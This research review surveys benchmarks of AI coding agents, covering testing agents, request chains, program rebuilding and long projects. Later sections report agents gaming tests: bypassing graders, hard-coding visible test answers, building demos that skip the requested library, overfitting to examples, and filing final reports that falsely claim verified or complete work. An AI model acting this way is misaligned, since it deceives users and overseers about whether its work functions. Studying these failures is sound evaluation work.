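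Guo and colleagues also compared the probes' results with the judgments of people who looked at screenshots from before and after 24 interactions. An early version of the evaluator counted a link as working if the page's address changed, and it agreed with people only half the time. Many pages replace their content without changing the address, and sometimes the address changes but the page shows an error. Checking for a change in content instead raised agreement to 88%. A probe that checks only for a visible response could still pass a "Book" button that displays "Booking confirmed" without saving the booking.

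### Sending an agent to use the page

An agent can follow an instruction such as "book a room for Tuesday" without knowing in advance what the button is called. On the booking page it would fill in the form, press "Book", see no change and report a failure.

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 219 tasks with about 3,000 tests. The tasks comprise 149 ordinary interfaces, such as dashboards and games, and 70 interactive 3D simulations. The agent can take up to 15 steps before it awards full, partial or no credit. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the eight models tested, got full credit for 35% of the ordinary interfaces and partial credit for another 22%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

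The testing agent's own mistakes can lower a page's grade. The agent may overlook the "Book" button, click beside it or run out of steps, and then report that booking doesn't work. Tsai and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts with people's on 100 samples from each of three models, and the verdicts matched on 82 to 86 samples per model. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, such as partial and full. In only one to five samples per model did one side give full credit and the other none.

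The testing agent's agreement with people also depended on how many steps it was allowed. It agreed with them 80% of the time with five steps and 86.7% of the time with 15. Running out of steps accounted for 6.7 points of disagreement at five steps and none at 15, where most of the remaining disagreement came from elements the agent couldn't find. A page can therefore lose marks because the agent ran out of steps, and this is more likely to happen with a complicated page than a simple one.

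Testing agents do much worse when nobody tells them what to test. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the original request and a generated website and asked them to write their own checklist and find the defects. GPT-5.1, the best overall, found a third of the known defects, and only about a quarter of the failures it reported were real. The models often mistook slow-loading pages for broken ones and tended to pass features when they saw no clear evidence either way. With a checklist written by people, GPT-5.1 found 63% of the defects, so much of its difficulty was in deciding what to check.

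In one of their examples, two people should not be able to book the same meeting room for overlapping times, but a request for a booking page may never say so. A tester who checks the page only against the written request will approve one that allows overlapping bookings. Newer models have replaced all ten in this experiment and may do better, but unstated requirements remain difficult.

Human testers also miss bugs. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people test 102 generated web applications by hand, then had agents test them again. The agents found a substantial number of bugs that the people had missed, so when a testing agent and a person disagree, the agent may sometimes be right.

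Liu and colleagues try to separate the tester's failures from the application's by measuring how much of the code the testing agent has run. A tool adds a counter to each statement of the application's JavaScript code. When three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. Separate model judges then score the recorded session, so the testing agent never sees the acceptance criteria. The benchmark has 369 requests from real users and 5,088 acceptance criteria.

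On the booking page, the counters would show that `saveBooking` had never run. The testing agent would get a hint to try making a booking, and its repeated failure to make one would be good evidence of a fault in the page. The method works less well if the coding agent left out `saveBooking`, because the counters only track code that exists, and the page could reach 100% coverage with no way to book a room.

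In a comparison on 360 applications, the hints raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%. The gain is small because the agent already reached most of the code without them. When the researchers inspected applications where coverage stayed below 70%, they typically found a fault that kept the agent from going further, such as a first page that immediately showed an error.

### Projects that do not start

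If the project doesn't start, none of the tests that use the page can run. The share of projects that fail to start varies widely between benchmarks, largely because their requirements differ.

In Tsai and colleagues' tests of ordinary interfaces, between 30% and 47% of the pages failed to build, depending on the model. But each model had only one attempt to write a single file, without being shown the error message. The models often used packages that weren't installed, and their instructions barred them from editing the file that lists packages. A coding agent working in a loop would usually run the build, read the error and fix it. In the 3D simulations, which needed no build step, 0 to 11% of the same models' attempts failed to produce a page that would start.

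Failure rates can be much lower with coding agents. Liu and colleagues could not deploy nine (2.4%) of the 369 applications that Claude Opus 5 built in Claude Code. Some lacked files and others declared the wrong network port. Dou and colleagues found that on Vision2Web, Claude Opus 4.8 delivered a running site for 98.5% of tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, did so for 48.5%.

Adding a database creates more ways for an app to fail. Guo and colleagues found that 2.9% of the Android projects whose server side they evaluated had an empty folder in place of the file that sets up the database. Others had invalid database commands or no instructions for building the server. Screenshots of the app could not have revealed these faults.

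Benchmarks usually count a project that doesn't start as zero in the average, which can hide why a model scored low. Qwen3.8-27B scored 45.7 for function on Vision2Web. Since the sites it failed to deliver counted as zero, those it delivered must have averaged about 94. They may have been the easier tasks, but the low overall score mainly reflects projects that never ran. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.9 with nearly every site running, so it lost most of its points on features that didn't work.

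### Partial credit or acceptance

An average score counts a broken "Book" button as one fault among many, but the page is useless to the company if that button doesn't work. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each application both ways. Its 100 problems come from interviews with more than 30 software developers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Each problem has several tasks, each with pass-or-fail criteria. The average task score gives partial credit.

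For the stricter score, the researchers decide before any agent starts work which criteria the user's main goal depends on, and make those mandatory. A core task, meaning one with at least one mandatory criterion, passes if the application meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The application is acceptable only if it starts and every core task passes in the same run.

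Suppose the booking page has five tasks. Four cover things like layout and room search, and the page does them perfectly. The fifth, making a booking, is the only core task and has five criteria. Three are mandatory: the booking appears in the list, it survives a reload, and the page rejects an overlapping booking and explains why. Two are minor: a message confirms the room, and the form clears afterwards.

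| Invented booking page | Booking criteria met | Average task score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button does nothing | 0 of 5 | 80% | No |
| Booking vanishes on reload | 4 of 5 | 96% | No |
| No confirmation message | 4 of 5 | 96% | Yes |
| No confirmation message, and form does not clear | 3 of 5 | 92% | No |

A page on which nobody can book a room scores 80%. Two pages score 96%, but only the one with the missing message is acceptable, because a missing booking matters more. The page that fails both minor criteria shows a weakness of the strict rule. It does everything essential, and many companies would happily use it, yet it falls below the 80% threshold for the core task.

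Real results show the same pattern. Five models running in the OpenHands harness averaged a task score of 87.7% on the 70 test problems, but only 51.5% of their applications were acceptable. On the other 30 problems, which the researchers used for closer analysis, almost a third of the rejected applications had scored at least 90%.

One of these was a personal finance dashboard with a score of 90.5%. When a user tried to transfer −5 dollars, the page silently removed the minus sign and asked the user to confirm a transfer of 5 dollars. After a valid transfer, some figures changed but the budget did not. It got full marks on five of its seven tasks and two-thirds on the other two, so these faults lowered its score by less than ten points, though they would deter most people from using it to manage their money.

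Another rejected application, an animation of an octopus playing the drums, is harder to judge. It met every mandatory criterion but failed because the octopus's arms did not taper naturally and the drums did not move when the sticks hit them, which left two core tasks below 80%. Of the rejected applications in this analysis, 29% met every mandatory criterion and failed only on core tasks.

The acceptance rate therefore depends on the threshold. On the same 30 problems, it was 58% when core tasks had to meet 75% of their criteria, 51% at 80% and 45% at 90%. A finding that half of the applications work thus reflects the acceptance rule as well as the models. The researchers did not check whether people would accept and reject the same applications.

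They did check individual criteria, and the judge model agreed with people on 83.5% of them. That rate is similar to those on the other benchmarks, but errors matter more when one failure can decide the outcome. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get ten verdicts all right only about 16% of the time. Many wrong verdicts don't affect the outcome, since an application with three faults is still unacceptable if the judge misses one. But a sound application with many criteria has many chances to be rejected by mistake.

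Partial credit makes large differences between models look small. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the weakest of 17 models met 87.2% of the functional criteria and the strongest met 97.6%. Applications have about seven such criteria on average. If failures were independent, the weakest model would meet all seven in about 38% of applications and the strongest in about 84%. Failures probably cluster in the same applications, which would raise both figures, but the gap users notice is likely to be wider than ten points.

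A model can also build an acceptable application on one attempt and an unacceptable one on the next. Qiao and colleagues ran each model three times on each problem, and on average 49% of problems had mixed results. If every attempt had the same 51.5% chance of success, about 75% of problems would have had mixed results, so some problems are consistently easy or hard for a given model. Each run repeated both the coding and the grading, so inconsistent grading may explain some of the mixed results.

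## Long work: chains of requests and whole programs

A benchmark like SWE-bench gives the agent a repository that people wrote, grades one patch and then discards it. In ordinary use the patch stays, and the next request builds on it. Suppose the company with the meeting-room page asks for three things in turn. The agent first makes the page store bookings, but it saves every end time an hour too early, and its tests don't check end times. It then adds a rule against overlapping bookings. The new code compares times correctly, but it lets two teams book the same room because the stored times are wrong. Finally, the agent adds a monthly report of room use, and the totals are too low. The second and third patches would have passed any fair test if the first had been correct.

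A benchmark of unattended work therefore has to keep the agent's code, including its mistakes. SWE-Milestone does this with 98 graded stages from seven projects. The best of 15 combinations of model and harness fully resolved 13.4% of the stages, only about one stage more than the runner-up. But Cuadron and Gupta point out that when failed work carries forward, a later stage may fail either because the agent's code is hard to build on or because it contains a mistake that nobody noticed. They designed BOBA-Bench, released in November 2026, to distinguish these two causes.

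### Twenty requests on one codebase

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the program and its tests, and their new tests serve as the hidden tests. A language model wrote the text of each request from those tests, and models from three companies all had to rate the text sufficient.

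The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and works on the repository as the previous request left it. Nobody tells it that it is working on a chain or whether its earlier work passed. After each submission, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that the developers later changed. The chain continues whatever the result. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

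| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Single requests completed on verified code | about 95% on average |
| Requests completed inside the agents' own chains | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| Chains that pass every test after request 20 | 51% on average |
| Chains with no silent miss or regression at any step | 39% on average |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7% of chains correct at the end and 55.8% correct throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39.2% and 27.5%.

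Completion rates ranged from 66% to 84%, although new failures occurred on only 8.6% of requests. A request counts as completed only if the tests that earlier requests left failing now pass too, so one unrepaired mistake can make every later request count as incomplete.

Grading only the last patch would have hidden most of this. At request 20, the models passed that request's own tests in 84% to 94% of the chains that got that far, but 29% to 55% of those chains still had a failing test from earlier work.

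One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, short labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work alone. GPT-5.6 built this and passed. Request 9 asked for the three decorators to stack on one function and did not mention using one alone. Working in a fresh conversation, the agent checked the project's history, saw that the decorators were new and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, passed all 41 visible application tests and reported the work complete. But the two decorators no longer worked alone, and they stayed broken until the end of the chain.

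That mistake is understandable because request 9 contained no warning and the agent had no memory of request 8. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempts. But the remaining five kept the old behaviour, so the request could be met.

### Small failure rates over twenty requests

If an agent succeeds on each request with probability p, and its failures are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all 20 requests in a chain is p²⁰. This is 0.54 for p = 0.97 and 0.29 for p = 0.94, close to the best and worst scores for chains that were correct throughout, 55.8% and 27.5%.

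The measured rates support this account. When a chain had no earlier failures, Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of requests and Claude Opus 4.8 about 6%. No model's failure rate was lower in the last five requests than in the first five. A constant failure rate predicts every model's score on its first attempts to within three percentage points.

The same arithmetic makes the contrast between 95% of requests and 51% of chains less surprising. An agent that succeeded on 95% of requests would complete 36% of chains without a failure, slightly fewer than the 39% observed. A chain is excluded from that 39% at its first failure, so the agent's later work on broken code can't lower the figure.

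However, the failures are not independent. On the first attempt, 44 of the chains were completed by none of the ten models and 46 were completed by all ten. If failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one of each. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Many of the failures therefore come from particular difficult requests, and a user whose project has none of them could do much better than the average.

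The gap between 39% and 51% comes from chains that broke and then recovered. Only 360 (21%) of the 1,697 first attempts in which something failed passed every test at the end. Repairs usually came within one or two requests or not at all.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

To find out whether agents write code that is hard to extend, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on two codebases. Developers had written all of the first codebase so far. The agent had written all of the second, retrying each request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the next request ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher on the agent's code than on the developers', and averaged one point lower.

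So verified agent code was nearly as good a base as human code, at least where agents could produce it. The comparison excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, because the agent never built a verified base for them. Those may be the projects where its code would have been hardest to build on.

A second experiment continued from silent misses. Across five models, the next request's own tests failed 27% of the time on average after a miss and 9% after verified work, excluding tests that were already failing. But a request that follows a miss may simply come from a harder part of the project, so the researchers also had three models attempt the same requests on the developers' code.

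| Model | Failures after its own silent miss | Failures on the same requests, developers' code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points |

The difference is too large to be chance for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, but it could be zero for Claude Fable 5, where about half of the original gap came from harder requests. There is good evidence that unverified mistakes cause further failures, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to vary between models.

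This effect influences the 51% less than the paper's title, *Built on Broken Assumptions*, suggests, because one unrepaired failure is enough to fail a chain. Later failures do affect the state of the code someone inherits. The 1,645 first attempts with a recorded first failure went on to have 3,142 more failures, almost two each.

### What one message can repair

The agents had usually run their own tests before submitting, and models asked to review finished code barely beat chance, so Cuadron and Gupta tried an external check. Whenever the code failed hidden tests after a request, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not why, and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request.

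This raised the average share of chains correct at the end from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for three of the ten models it was too small to rule out chance. But the repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and a typical chain took about 180 to 740 calls without them. The share of chains in which working behaviour broke also rose by 3 to 9 points, because the agent began each repair in a new conversation and had to work out again how its own code was meant to behave.

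Other runs kept a single conversation for the whole chain, so their results can't be compared with the 51% and 59%. In those runs, one message led five models to repair 29% to 45% of their silent misses. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect, since the mistakes agents fix are likely to be milder.

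Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 46% of their misses in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 30% when it didn't. Without the test names, they needed about three rounds to do as well, and more than 40% of the misses remained after eight rounds.

In these experiments the message came from the hidden tests, so it was always right. A user who tries out a feature will miss some faults and sometimes object to code that works. In a test with two models, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit.

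### How closely the chains resemble real projects

All the projects are in Python and many are small, with a median of 424 lines when the first chain begins. The requests also depend on one another less than the word "chain" implies. In the typical chain, the longest sequence in which each request uses something introduced by a previous one has about six links.

No person has yet reviewed the model-written request texts for completeness. When two models tried the requests one at a time on the developers' code, a fifth of the requests went unsolved in every attempt. A model that re-examined suspicious cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to the tests. If the tests caused the same share of first failures, removing those failures would raise the 39% to about 46%. That would weaken the result but not overturn it. Another attempt or another model also passed nearly all of the failed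 requests when given a correct starting point.

The tests for earlier requests also stay hidden, which is a more important difference from normal work. In most real projects, developers add the tests for accepted work to the repository, where the agent can run them. Cuadron and Gupta tried making these tests visible while comparing human and agent code, and success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for both models with clean data, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. These models were failing only about 5% to 7% of such requests, so the visible tests eliminated most of their failures. Part of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Still, an agent in a well-tested project could probably work much longer before something broke. In the cleo chain, two visible tests would have shown GPT-5.6 that there was existing behavior to preserve.

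### Rebuilding a program from its executable

Another way to test long work is to ask for a whole program at once. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent must write source code that behaves the same way, in a programming language of its choice and without internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

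Another agent wrote the hidden tests by running the original program with many inputs and recording what it did. For jq, a tool that extracts data from JSON files, a test might run a query and compare the printed output with the original's. The tests check only the program's behavior, so a solution can't fail for using a different function name, as sometimes happened with SWE-bench. The agent being tested can also run the original program when it is unsure what the program should do.

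None of the nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3% of tasks). All nine models have newer successors, so these results from May 2026 probably understate what agents can do now.

Passing every test is a very strict standard here, because the typical task has 770 tests. A program with an independent 99% chance of passing each test would pass all of them 0.04% of the time. Real failures cluster, so a perfect score is more likely than that, but a program can be useful without one.

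Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of functionality that works, and that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, like the broken "Book" button on the booking page.

The agents had little reason to stop early. They could compare their version with the original as often as they liked within limits of six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98% of runs they submitted before reaching a limit. GPT 5.4 typically ran 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit. A lack of outside information might explain failures in BOBA-Bench, but it can't explain these, because the agent could have found the correct answer to any test by trying the right inputs on the original.

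Vetto has since audited the original ProgramBench tasks and found several kinds of fault, including duplicated tests, defective environments, openings for reward hacking and unfair requirements. Its *ProgramBench Vetted* contains 50 new tasks in the same format. Vetto has five models write tests independently, in up to 15 separate attempts, then removes the tests that repeat or restate one another. Other models inspect each task and try to cheat on it, and people make the final decision.

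Removing duplicate tests changes partial scores but not which programs pass every test. If 40 of 100 tests check the same help message, a program that prints the message and does nothing else scores 40%. If only one copy of that test is kept, the program scores 1 out of 61, or less than 2%. Unfair tests are more serious, since one is enough to fail a correct program.

### Projects that would take a person weeks

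In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 larger projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One project, which has about 3,600 tests, is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many computers, in a different programming language. Another is to build a copy of the workplace chat service Slack. The copy has to pass 129 tests of its programming interface, 11 of its gateway to an older chat system and three in which part of the system crashes. A model then uses the site through a browser to judge the user interface, and the final score is the lower of the test result and the model's rating.

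Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each of the 20 projects five times, for 1,300 runs in all. None succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, though a rate near 30% is an achievement on work of this size. The models are from June 2026 or earlier, and 20 projects are too few to rank them precisely.

Desai and colleagues had a model sort 526 failures from ten of the projects by main cause. The agent submitted code that didn't work in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, engaged in reward hacking in 15% and stopped too early in 8%. Poor self-checking was the main cause in 4%, but their summary gives it more weight because they found signs of it in 524 of the 526 failures. That finding is almost true by definition, because better testing might have exposed nearly any fault that the hidden tests caught.

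The timeouts are also hard to interpret because nobody told the agents their time limit, which ranged from two to ten hours depending on the project. Without knowing the limit, a person might also misjudge what to do first.

Longer runs did not have better results. Within each project, the fifth of runs that used the most text passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the least. One run repeated the same tool call 877 times in a row. This doesn't show that agents should stop sooner, since an agent that is stuck will keep going and so use more text.

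In 10% of runs, the agent submitted work designed to bypass the grader. The checks caught all 132 cases the audit identified, though such an audit can't detect tricks that leave no trace. With a weaker grader, some of these runs would have looked like successes.

### Why most tests can pass while few tasks are finished

SWE-CoWork, unlike the other benchmarks, requires the agent to find out what the work is. It places the agent in a simulated software company with 101 assignments in 101 repositories. For each assignment, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the two best of 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed under 8% of the assignments (at most eight).

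Poor communication caused part of the trouble. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Missing information can't explain all the failures, though, because 31% of the requirements that agents reported as finished failed their tests. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, but the number of completed assignments did not improve.

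If the 63% is an average over assignments, an agent could reach it by passing every test on 63% of them and none on the rest, or by passing 63% of the tests on every assignment and finishing none. The real result is close to the second pattern. The agent completed 8% of the assignments, so it must have passed an average of about 60% of the tests on the others, which means nearly all of those were partly done.

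Faisal describes a milder case from Stripe, whose benchmark has agents connect software to its payment system. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. If a run that passes every check scores 100%, the other runs averaged 69%.

Which figure is more useful depends on who will finish the work. A developer who plans to finish it can save a lot of time with an assignment that is 60% done, provided they can tell which parts are done. The completion rate matters more to someone who wants to hand over the whole task.

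The two figures can also respond very differently to progress. Suppose an assignment has 20 independent requirements. Raising the success rate on each from 63% to 79%, the same 16 points as in SWE-CoWork, lifts the chance of meeting all 20 from almost zero to about 1%. In a set of 101 assignments, that is about one more completed, too small a change to notice. Raising the success rate from 97% to 99%, only 2 points, lifts the chance of meeting all 20 from 54% to 82%.

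## Experiments on what agents build when they can see the tests

In the twenty-request chains, two models failed much less often when they could run the tests for earlier requests. Cuadron and Gupta found that the tests helped about equally whether agents or developers had written the existing code. These results seem to support giving an agent as many tests as possible, but an agent that can run the tests may work towards passing them and neglect whatever they don't cover. Its high score will not show this neglect.

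### A library that its own demo does not use

Suppose the company with the meeting-room page asks for a booking form that its offices can add to their websites. The agent builds a package containing the form, plus a sample page to demonstrate it. The tests open the sample page, make a booking and pass. But the agent put the booking logic in the sample page instead of the package, so an office that installs the package gets a form that can't book anything.

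Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, found this kind of failure in an experiment at Microsoft. They had agents rebuild a table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's set of ready-made interface parts, to work in Angular instead of React (two frameworks for building web pages). Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the arrow keys. The agents had to deliver a library, a package of components that other developers can use in their own pages, and their instructions ruled out "monolithic demos". The working React version served as the specification, so the Angular version had to behave the same way.

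The grader ran 222 tests in a browser. A library shows nothing until a page uses it, so the tests operated a demo page. The original React table passes all 222.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests and had to check its work in its own way. In the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the same access, but the instructions omitted that warning and told it to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

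Besides scoring each run, the researchers audited the code. They looked at sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation, which all have to keep track of state, such as which rows the user has selected. For each function, they searched the library for code that implements it, then checked whether the demo calls that code.

| Model | Condition | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Functions the demo handles without the library (of 4) |
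|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, – |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

A dash means that the agent built no demo the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one that used the agent's library. One of the researchers' demos mistakenly supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

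In seven of the 12 runs with tests available, the demo bypassed the library for at least one function, with 20 bypasses in all. In 12 of these cases, the library contained code for the function but the demo never called it. In the other eight, the library had no code for the function.

To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled library code and ran the tests again, a method called ablation. They took one run from each model that had passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing, and replaced the library's resizing method with one that does nothing. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of the resizing code. In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 failed. Disabling library code changed no test results in the 12 cases where the audit had found the code unused, but it made tests fail in all three cases where the audit had found that the demo relied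 on the library.

Ablation shows that the demo doesn't use the library's code, not that the code is faulty. The researchers scored these runs only on the agents' own demos, so some of the 12 unused versions may work. The eight missing versions are clearer failures. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library, yet its final message listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had built.

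The runs without tests did produce real libraries, but these lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The tests the agents wrote themselves checked pieces of code outside a browser and missed faults that appear only when someone clicks or drags. In one run, Claude considered a browser test and decided it wasn't necessary. In all six runs with the researchers' tests, Claude wrote none of its own and left out the file needed to publish the library, even in the four runs whose demo used the library throughout.

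Being able to see the tests may not explain all of this. The tests required a demo page with particular examples, so an agent that ran them had to build that page too, and editing a failing example was often the quickest way to fix it. Still, in one GPT-5.5 run the agent stated early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was trying to pass the tests rather than fulfill the request.

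The warning had no clear effect. Claude bypassed its library in two of three runs without the warning and in none of the three with it, but if the warning made no difference, both bypasses would still occur in the runs without it one time in five. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in all five runs in which it ran the tests, with or without the warning. In the remaining run it never ran them, and delivered a working but incomplete library in about nine minutes.

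These results come from one task and two models in one harness, and both models now have successors. The experiment shows that an agent can pass nearly every test without delivering what the user asked for, even when the tests are fair, but Ma and colleagues do not establish how common this is.

### Features that work alone and fail together

Another way to look for neglected work is to compare an agent's score on tests it can see with its score on tests it can't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has visible tests that check one feature at a time and hidden tests that combine the same features. The written specification covers the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

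If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests that a program passes in each set, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

One of the tasks is to build a database that answers SQL queries. A query might join a list of employees to a list of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. The visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately. Agents often wrote separate code for each, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the joining code had added. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine percentage points.

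Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to revise its work, using one of three search methods to decide which versions to build on. Visible scores were close to the maximum in most combinations. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with every search method. Codex had its largest gap when the outer program always kept the version with the best visible score, but OpenCode did better with that method than with a branching search. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Since each agent ran different models, these results can't show which harness is best.

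The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Part of this growth comes from the tests. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. Larger programs also have many more ways for features to interact, since ten features make 45 pairs and 40 features make 780. The visible score would therefore be a weaker measure of a large program even if the agent worked the same way on small and large programs.

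### What a gap can and cannot show

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements, so an agent that had met the specification would pass both sets. A gap therefore shows that the agent didn't meet the specification, but the agent may have tried and failed. The joining, grouping and filtering code in the SQL example did what the visible tests required. Zhao and colleagues say that such failures aren't deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

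In the task of building a C compiler, a Codex run submitted a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the fake one because its visible score was higher, so the rule for choosing between versions is partly at fault. The real compiler's ten-point gap between visible and hidden scores was far smaller than the SQL program's, though it passed only slightly more of its hidden tests than the SQL program did.

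Another experiment added visible tests that combine features, which gives some idea of when agents lack ability and when they lack information. If the agents had only needed to know that the combinations mattered, the gap should have shrunk. In the SQL task it fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could handle many of the combinations once visible tests covered them. The gap grew by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others, so the combinations in those tasks were probably too hard for the agents.

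*OWE-Bench* (2026) lists further reasons for a gap, including harder hidden cases and random variation, and uses a control to allow for them. In a task about designing concrete buildings, its researchers scored the best-known designs on the same visible and hidden cases as the agents' designs. The agents' scores fell by 0.107 more from the visible to the hidden cases than the best-known designs' scores did (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The same control wouldn't help with the SQL task, because the reference program there passes every test and so has a gap of zero however much harder the hidden tests are.

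Code that agents tune on visible cases can also perform well on unseen ones. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four agents improved existing algorithms using a set of practice problems. On 180 larger, unseen scheduling problems, the improved algorithms' average gap to the reference solutions was 0.45% to 1.08%, compared with 2.05% for the original algorithm. But the practice scores were a poor basis for choosing between agents, because the agents' ranking changed on unseen problems. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, the agent that came first in practice came last on the unseen problems.

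### Two examples and a written requirement

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less information. In each task, a coding agent, called the builder, must produce another agent for a particular job, such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder starts from nothing. It gets a written requirement and two example cases, and can submit its work up to ten times for scores and feedback on those examples. The researchers then run the finished agent on six cases the builder never saw.

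Of the 50 runs on these ten tasks, 11 finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one, Qwen3.6 built a database tool that could handle only the two example requests. The tool scored 96 on the examples and failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

The builder had clearly overfitted that tool, fitting it to the examples instead of the job. Most failures are harder to classify. The unseen cases test more of the specification, because they include requirements that the examples leave out. And in 157 of 270 unseen cases (58%), the delivered agent crashed, ran out of time or produced no valid output, which can happen without overfitting.

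Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison because their example and unseen cases come from the same pool, so neither set should be harder. In these tasks, the builder improves an agent that already works. The builders gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. Some of the difference is luck, because the benchmark keeps the version that did best on the examples, and in 19 of 25 runs that version solved at most one more case than the next best. But in 14 of the 25 runs, the researchers found code fitted to the kinds of task in the examples. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro run gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the unseen cases.

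Wang and colleagues also compared the builders' final reports with the records of their runs. The records contradicted six of the 42 reports on agents built from nothing and three of the 19 reports on improved agents. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5%. The other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure.

In four of the six cases, the builder reported that its code worked, or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tried. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation in order. In the feedback one round earlier, both examples had scored 5 points out of 100 and had no matching citations.

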